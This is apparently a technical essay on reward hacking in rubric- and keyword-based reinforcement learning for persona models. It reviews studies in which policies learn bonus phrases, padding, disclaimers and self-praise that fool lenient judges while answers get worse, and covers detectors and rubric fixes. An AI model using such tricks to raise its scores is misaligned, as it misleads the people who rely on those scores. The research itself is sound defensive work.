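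The odds ratio measures how strongly a feature is associated with good work in the first 60 steps, before any hacking. It is the odds that a successful reply has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. If 10% of unsuccessful replies contain self-praise, the odds are 1 to 9, or 0.11. With an odds ratio of 0.53, the odds for successful replies are about 0.06, so 5.6% of them contain self-praise.

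Within each set of prompts, features with higher odds ratios led to hacking sooner. The researchers suggest that the policy learns a feature along with good answers when the two tend to occur together, whereas learning to give good answers discourages a feature that tends to occur with poor ones. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on six runs, and the pattern holds less well across the two sets of prompts. "Empower" had the highest ratio but led to hacking later than two of the medical features. How often a feature appears at the start of training probably matters too, as it did for Egashira and colleagues' phrases.

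Once hacking began, it usually spread quickly. The share of replies with the feature rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the format bonus. The format may have spread slowly because it was hard to write. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

The team also built an agent to find when hacking starts from the training logs. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, replies and total scores, but not to how much of each score comes from the bonus. It compares early replies with late ones, guesses what has changed, tests the guess with short programs, and then narrows down the step where hacking began. The best version placed four of the six starting points within the researchers' own range of uncertainty and missed the other two by five and six steps.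 Simpler monitors that read a few replies at fixed intervals failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test couldn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

### What carries over to personas

Neither the IFBench experiment nor CHERRL measured persona consistency, so their numbers can't be used to predict how much a keyword reward would weaken a character. But the same mechanism applies. GRPO reinforces everything in a passing reply, even though the keyword check covers only a small part of it, which probably explains the stray snippets of code in RAIDEN-R1's output.

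RAIDEN-R1 kept a single key only if four other models all used it in their replies. This selects words closely associated with good answers, and CHERRL's odds ratios suggest that a policy will learn to produce such words early. This is what the designer wants at first, but once almost every reply contains the key, the keyword reward varies too little between replies to train the policy further or keep the persona's voice from slipping.

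The policy can't satisfy persona keys by learning one word, because "Fuzhou" earns a reward only for a character from Fuzhou, whereas "empower" earned its bonus on every prompt. It would need a habit that works for many characters, and the obvious one is reciting the profile. A developer can look for this with a program that counts how many profile facts each reply mentions that the user didn't ask about. If that count rises during training along with the pass rate, the policy is probably learning to recite the profile.

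## When the rubric is satisfied and the answer gets worse

A rubric covers more of a reply than a keyword search does, but a model can still raise its rubric score while its answers get worse. This can happen when the judge credits a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, such as marking a rambling speech by Ilse the clockmaker as curt. It can also happen when the judge scores every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters. Ilse could meet all five of her criteria and still insult a grieving child, because nobody wrote a criterion about that.

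A better judge can fully solve only the first problem. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two problems in experiments at Scale AI. They trained models on medical and scientific questions rather than characters, but their reward was the weighted share of criteria met, which a persona rubric would also use.

### Credit for criteria that the reply doesn't meet

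Mahmoud and colleagues trained their main policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science prompts, using rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. In each subject, they trained it once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 steps, a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded replies to 300 test prompts with the same rubrics. The panel had no influence on training, so any gap between its scores and the training judge's comes from how the judges apply the rubric.

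To track that gap, the team looked at the criteria that the policy had just learned to pass:

exploitation rate = Σ (w × N × J) / Σ (w × N)

Here w is a criterion's weight. N is 1 if the training judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint, and J is 1 if all three panel members reject it. If the training judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

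| Subject | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

A rate of 39% is compatible with a judge that agrees with the panel on 83% of criteria, because the untrained model meets few criteria in the first place. Suppose the panel accepts 25% of them, which is close to the untrained model's score. GPT-4o-mini wrongly credits 10.3% of all criteria and misses 6.8%, so it would credit 25 − 6.8 + 10.3 = 28.5%, and more than a third of those credits would be wrong.

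The exploitation rate could also rise without any hacking. A policy that runs out of real improvements earns fewer correct new credits, so the judge's ordinary mistakes make up more of the total. But other evidence suggests that the policy did get worse. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to it. The exploitation rate under the weak judge also climbed by about 25 points for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

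The panel is an imperfect standard. Its members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 against medical and science experts on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights passes and failures equally. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, roughly the same as the panel's members, so some of its apparent errors may be the panel's. GPT-4o-mini did worse, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

### How judges get it wrong

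The four runs produced 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why each one happened, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. The last column of the table gives an invented example of each kind of error, using Ilse.

| Error | Share | A case from the experiments | How it could look for Ilse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion required at least three items with an explanation of each, and the judge accepted several examples without checking for this | "Is curt and hides her feelings" passes a short reply about her grief |
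| The judge treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | The reply made a recommendation but left out the required reason for it | "Says she has not forgiven Anton" passes a reply that only changes the subject |
| The judge matches too loosely | 29.4% | The reply was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim | "Names Graz" passes "a little shop in Austria" |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. Splitting compound criteria should therefore help with either judge, but it wouldn't help much with the other two kinds of error, since a judge can also read too much into a simple criterion.

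*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) describes an especially clear case of this. A patient with a stent asks how often to go for checkups and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge gives it credit for meeting the criterion.

They then tested how much such credits depend on what a reply contains, and found that the content the criterion required made a surprisingly small difference. GPT-5.5 deleted this content from 1,000 replies that had earned credit in training, leaving the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini gave credit in 93.1% of cases and GPT-5.4-mini in 95.0%.

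One such mistake can reverse GRPO's update on a reply. Suppose four replies deserve 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and the judge wrongly raises the last to 0.6. That reply now scores above the group's mean of 0.525, so training makes it more likely. With its correct score, it would fall below the mean of 0.475, and training would make it less likely.

### Making the judge find the evidence

Designers can reduce these errors without using a stronger judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* splits the grading of any criterion with a definite answer into two steps. A language model extracts the relevant value from the reply without being given the correct one, and a program then compares the two. For Ilse, the model would report which city she names without being told that the answer is Graz.

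The Huawei team behind this method tested it on questions about images, using 1,000 bad replies they wrote of four kinds, including replies that contain reasoning but no final answer. With the method, the judge wrongly credited 11.5% of criteria on those unfinished replies, compared with 15.7% when it was given the correct values and 15.1% when no program did the comparison. On replies written to fool the judge, the figures were 18.0%, 22.4% and 21.2%. The improvement is modest, and accuracy on ordinary replies stayed at about 95% throughout. But the method works only when a reply contains a value to extract, so it can't help check Ilse's curtness.

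Fan and Yoon ask the judge for three scores on each criterion: whether the reply satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. In the stent example, the reply never asks where the patient lives, so the second score should be close to zero even if the first is high. The same rule could help with the criterion "says she has not forgiven Anton", but a judge that requires explicit evidence might reject a subtle line such as "He can come and ask".

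### Better rubric scores, worse answers

The strong judge's scores stayed close to the panel's in the medical run, so that run is a good test of the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the trained model's answers with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

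They also rated each answer from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Training improved only completeness. In the same run, the HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.316, so even a separate benchmark can fail to show the decline if it also scores answers with a rubric.

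The instructions for the comparison without a rubric work against the trained model. The judges had to score concision separately and rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. Other instructions might have produced a smaller majority for the untrained model. No people took part in the comparison. But the fall in factual correctness is hard to attribute to taste.

A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not remove it. GPT-5.4's overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. In science it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

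### Presence and absence

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics give too much weight to what a reply includes and too little to what it should avoid. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what each one checks. Criteria that reward a reply for including something carried 90.2% of the weight. Criteria that check for errors or forbid something carried 8.6%, and the rest fit neither group.

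The imbalance is understandable, because someone who knows the answer to a medical question can list the facts that belong in it but can't list every way a reply could be misleading, bloated, off the point or overconfident. A rubric writer who works from a good reference answer will also notice what it contains much more easily than what it avoids.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example, also from RubricHub. The question is at what age children commonly get nursemaid's elbow, a partial dislocation, and one sentence would answer it. The rubric's 16 criteria require, among other things, a section titled "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors, the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice. Some of these criteria are keyword checks run by a language model. Only two of the 16 call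 for a brief, focused answer.

In the medical run, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for the other group fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any answer, rose most, from 25.6% to 60.4%. Specific factual claims rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. Answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800.

Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, so that differences in difficulty between prompts wouldn't affect the result. Answers that met more inclusion criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53) and to contain more incorrect claims (0.20), but their error rate hardly changed (−0.01). They contained more mistakes because they made more claims, and a similar share of those claims was wrong.

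This evidence is correlational, as the team acknowledge. They didn't run the direct test, which would be to train a model on the same rubrics with more weight on errors and omissions. Judges with and without a rubric did disagree less on HealthBench, where inclusion criteria carry 76.1% of the weight. But the answers' overall score also fell less there, from 4.64 to 4.41, and HealthBench's rubrics can't explain that because the policy never trained on them.

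### Finding the peak

A policy trained on an imperfect reward often improves before it gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton described this pattern for learned reward models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). As training continued, the score from a better "gold" reward model rose and then fell.

Yang, Guo and colleagues found the same pattern with rubrics. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost 20 times as much, grade the model's replies to separate test prompts. In medicine, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same replies climbed to 72%. In science, the score Claude gave fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600.

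A developer could simply stop at the peak, but finding it seems to require an expensive judge. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper signal, which they call the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy writes ten replies to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. The same policy then computes how probable those replies are with and without the rubric:

Δ = average of (ℓ without the rubric − ℓ with the rubric)

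Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token. Δ is normally negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy learns to write the same kind of reply without seeing the rubric as it would if it saw it.

Within each of the four runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. Under the weak judge, both peaked partway through training while the training reward kept rising, so the reward alone could not show when to stop.

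Δ doesn't detect faults in the rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, including its errors. Under the strong judge, Δ kept improving until the last checkpoint, but in medicine the panel preferred the untrained model to that checkpoint.

In the same experiment, the panel gave the untrained medical model 0.75 when it could read the rubric. The policy trained with the weak judge reached at most 0.38 without reading it. A developer can't show the model a medical rubric in normal use because it gives away the answer, but many criteria in a persona rubric come from a profile that the model reads anyway. A developer could put "is curt with strangers" in the prompt and see how much is left to train. If little is left, Δ will also start near zero and be less informative.

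### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the method from Yang, Guo and colleagues, removes a random part of the rubric from the reward at every training step:

R = Σ (m × w × c) / Σ (m × w)

As before, w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the reply meets that criterion. The new term, m, is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if the program has dropped it. The program always keeps at least three criteria. The judge still grades the whole rubric, so the method needs no extra calls.

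All the replies in a GRPO group share one set of dropped criteria, because otherwise the comparison between them would depend on which criteria were dropped for each reply. Ilse's Reply A names Graz but talks at length about her pain, while Reply B is curt but leaves out the city. If the program graded A on Graz, Anton's death and forgiveness, and B on curtness, reticence and forgiveness, both would score 1 and GRPO would have no difference between them to train on.

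The table shows Claude's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medicine: best score | Medicine: average, steps 400–600 | Science: best score | Science: average, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout makes little difference to the best score, but it slows the later decline. The largest gain is 7 points, in science. Even there, with half the criteria dropped, the score fell by 16.4 points between its peak and step 600, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping 60% of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none.

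The smaller gains may be noise. Nearly every result comes from a single run, but the team trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the model without dropout. The 7-point gain in science is large enough to take more seriously, though a second run would help confirm it.

Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that dropout works because a shortcut is no longer rewarded at every step. A model that opens every answer with a neat bulleted summary is rewarded for being "well-organized" only when that criterion is kept. But they also show that dropout leaves the average push from each criterion unchanged, apart from a common scale. Instead, it adds noise, especially for replies whose advantage depends on one criterion. They present this account as an intuition, not an established mechanism. If it is right, dropout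 slows the learning of a shortcut without removing the reward for it, which fits the reduced but continuing decline.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. The team therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a whole, which raised the reported averages by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. However, the 2.8-point gain is for the 4-billion-parameter medical model and compares the later run of each method. In the earlier pair of runs, grouping scored 1.1 points lower.

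Randomly removing criteria also can't add one that nobody wrote. If Ilse's rubric has no criterion against insulting children, no subset of it will have one either.

### Saying what a reply must not do

If a rubric lacks a prohibition, the obvious fix is to add one. Mahmoud and colleagues use a formula that gives a reply the weight of a negative criterion when it avoids the fault. The main drawback is the work of writing these criteria, which Yang, Guo and colleagues give as a reason to prefer dropout. Rubric writers can also prohibit only the faults they think of.

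*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a form of negative criterion and argues that the weighted sum is also to blame, because easy extras can make up for missing advice. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", a model trained this way replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both criteria physicians had written for the case.

Before any training, the researchers edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9 points, and recommending a needless high-risk test did not lower it at all. A designer could run the same check on a persona rubric in an afternoon by adding a stray catchphrase to some good replies and removing the best line from others.

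Their own method, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups. A reply earns a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B in medicine. Coverage is the ordinary HealthBench score. Appropriateness uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

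| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric without the stated failures | 34.9 | 34.5 |

Combining the criteria differently, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. The stated failures added only 2.3 points, about as much as scores varied between runs. Before training, though, they had produced a 5.8-point penalty for the needless test, so they did change what the reward discouraged. Shortening the answers by 42% hardly helped, which suggests that length alone isn't the problem.

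No version came close to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up the scores from its groups of criteria, so extra material still raises the reward, and its answers were about three times as long as the untrained model's. Stricter grouping can also weaken the training signal. With all the criteria in one group, every reply got the same reward in about two thirds of the GRPO groups, so those groups provided no training signal.

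A persona rubric could do less harm than the medical results suggest, because a character's reply has something in common with both dialogue and writing. With the same weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine and 11.2 in science, but only 7.1 in dialogue, and it rose by 16.0 in writing. Two judges without a rubric also preferred the trained writing model almost every time. The researchers don't know why writing improved, but they suggest that a writing model may work new material into a text where a medical one appends it.

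Suppose a persona is a retired harbor pilot, and her rubric has two equally weighted criteria, "mentions her childhood" and "uses nautical slang". A user asks when the last ferry leaves. "Quarter past six, and it won't wait for you" suits her but scores 0. "Ahoy, matey! When I was a wee lass I stowed away on that very ferry, shiver me timbers. Quarter past six!" scores 1. Three negative criteria would catch the padding: she brings up her childhood unprompted, she invents an event that isn't in her profile, and she uses stock pirate phrases that no working pilot would. With all five criteria weighted equally, the plain answer scores 3/5 and the padded one 2/5. But the reply "Aye" uses slang and avoids all three faults, so it scores 4/5 without telling the user anything. The designer also has to require an answer to the question, preferably as an essential criterion whose failure sets the reward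 to zero. It would also help to reward the childhood story only when someone asks for it.

### Revising the rubric

The harbor pilot's "Aye" is easy to spot in a response but harder to predict, so some methods revise the rubric based on what the model writes.

Fan and Yoon do this during training. After each stage, a language model reads recent replies and proposes clearer wording for a criterion, such as changing "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The program keeps the change only if it makes the judge agree more closely with a set of reference judgments and passes a check that the requirement's meaning hasn't changed. It also gives more weight to the kinds of criteria that the policy fails most often, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one.

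Compared with GRPO and a fixed judge, the whole method raised accuracy on PubMedQA, a medical question set, by 6.0 to 20.4 points depending on the model, and scores on the hardest part of HealthBench by 2.5 to 3.2 points. These results don't isolate the effect of the revisions, because the method also changes the judge's questions, the training prompts and the reward. The method needs a lot of preparation, including a second version of every prompt with one important fact changed and a bank of questions to test what each reply conveys.

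The rule that a revision must preserve the meaning stops the rubric from drifting towards whatever the policy already does, but it also prevents revisions from adding a missing requirement. A separate factor in the reward partly makes up for this by reducing the score of irrelevant, incoherent or padded replies by up to half.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for missing requirements before training starts. Their method, RubricArmor, has language models attack and repair each rubric in turn:

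1. An attacker writes a reply that should pass every criterion while failing the task, and explains the failure.
2. The ordinary judge checks that the reply really does pass. A second judge, which can't see the rubric, checks that the failure is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the bad reply now fails at least one criterion and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact.

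In one example, a reply correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, and the repaired one also catches the wrong continent.

The repaired rubrics picked the stronger of two replies with an average accuracy of 77.1% on nine test sets, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best rival method. On one benchmark, the average number of criteria grew only from 4.36 to 4.66, so most of the improvement came from better criteria rather than longer lists. Writing out the bad replies also helped, since accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible failures.

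Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 user requests. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval, adjusted for answer length, rose from 28.9% to 33.6% with RubricArmor and to 30.2% with the original rubrics. The method can take up to seven rounds of model calls for each prompt, although more than half of the prompts stopped early, and the developer has to run it only once.

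They reasonably describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect, because they didn't track a reference panel's scores during training to see whether the usual decline still occurred. Their training was also short, about 47 updates according to the published settings. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness had already dropped sharply after 50 steps, but the decline that Yang, Guo and colleagues saw in medicine began around step 240.

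For personas, this kind of attack automates the designer's search for the worst reply that still passes. An attacker would probably find the harbor pilot's "Ahoy, matey!" in the first round. Recognizing that the reply is bad acting is harder, and that is the second judge's job. In RubricArmor, the same model attacks, confirms the failures and repairs the rubric. A person who knows the character could confirm the failures instead. That would be slow for 2,000 unrelated requests, but less so for a persona, because many conversations with the harbor pilot could share the same few negative criteria.
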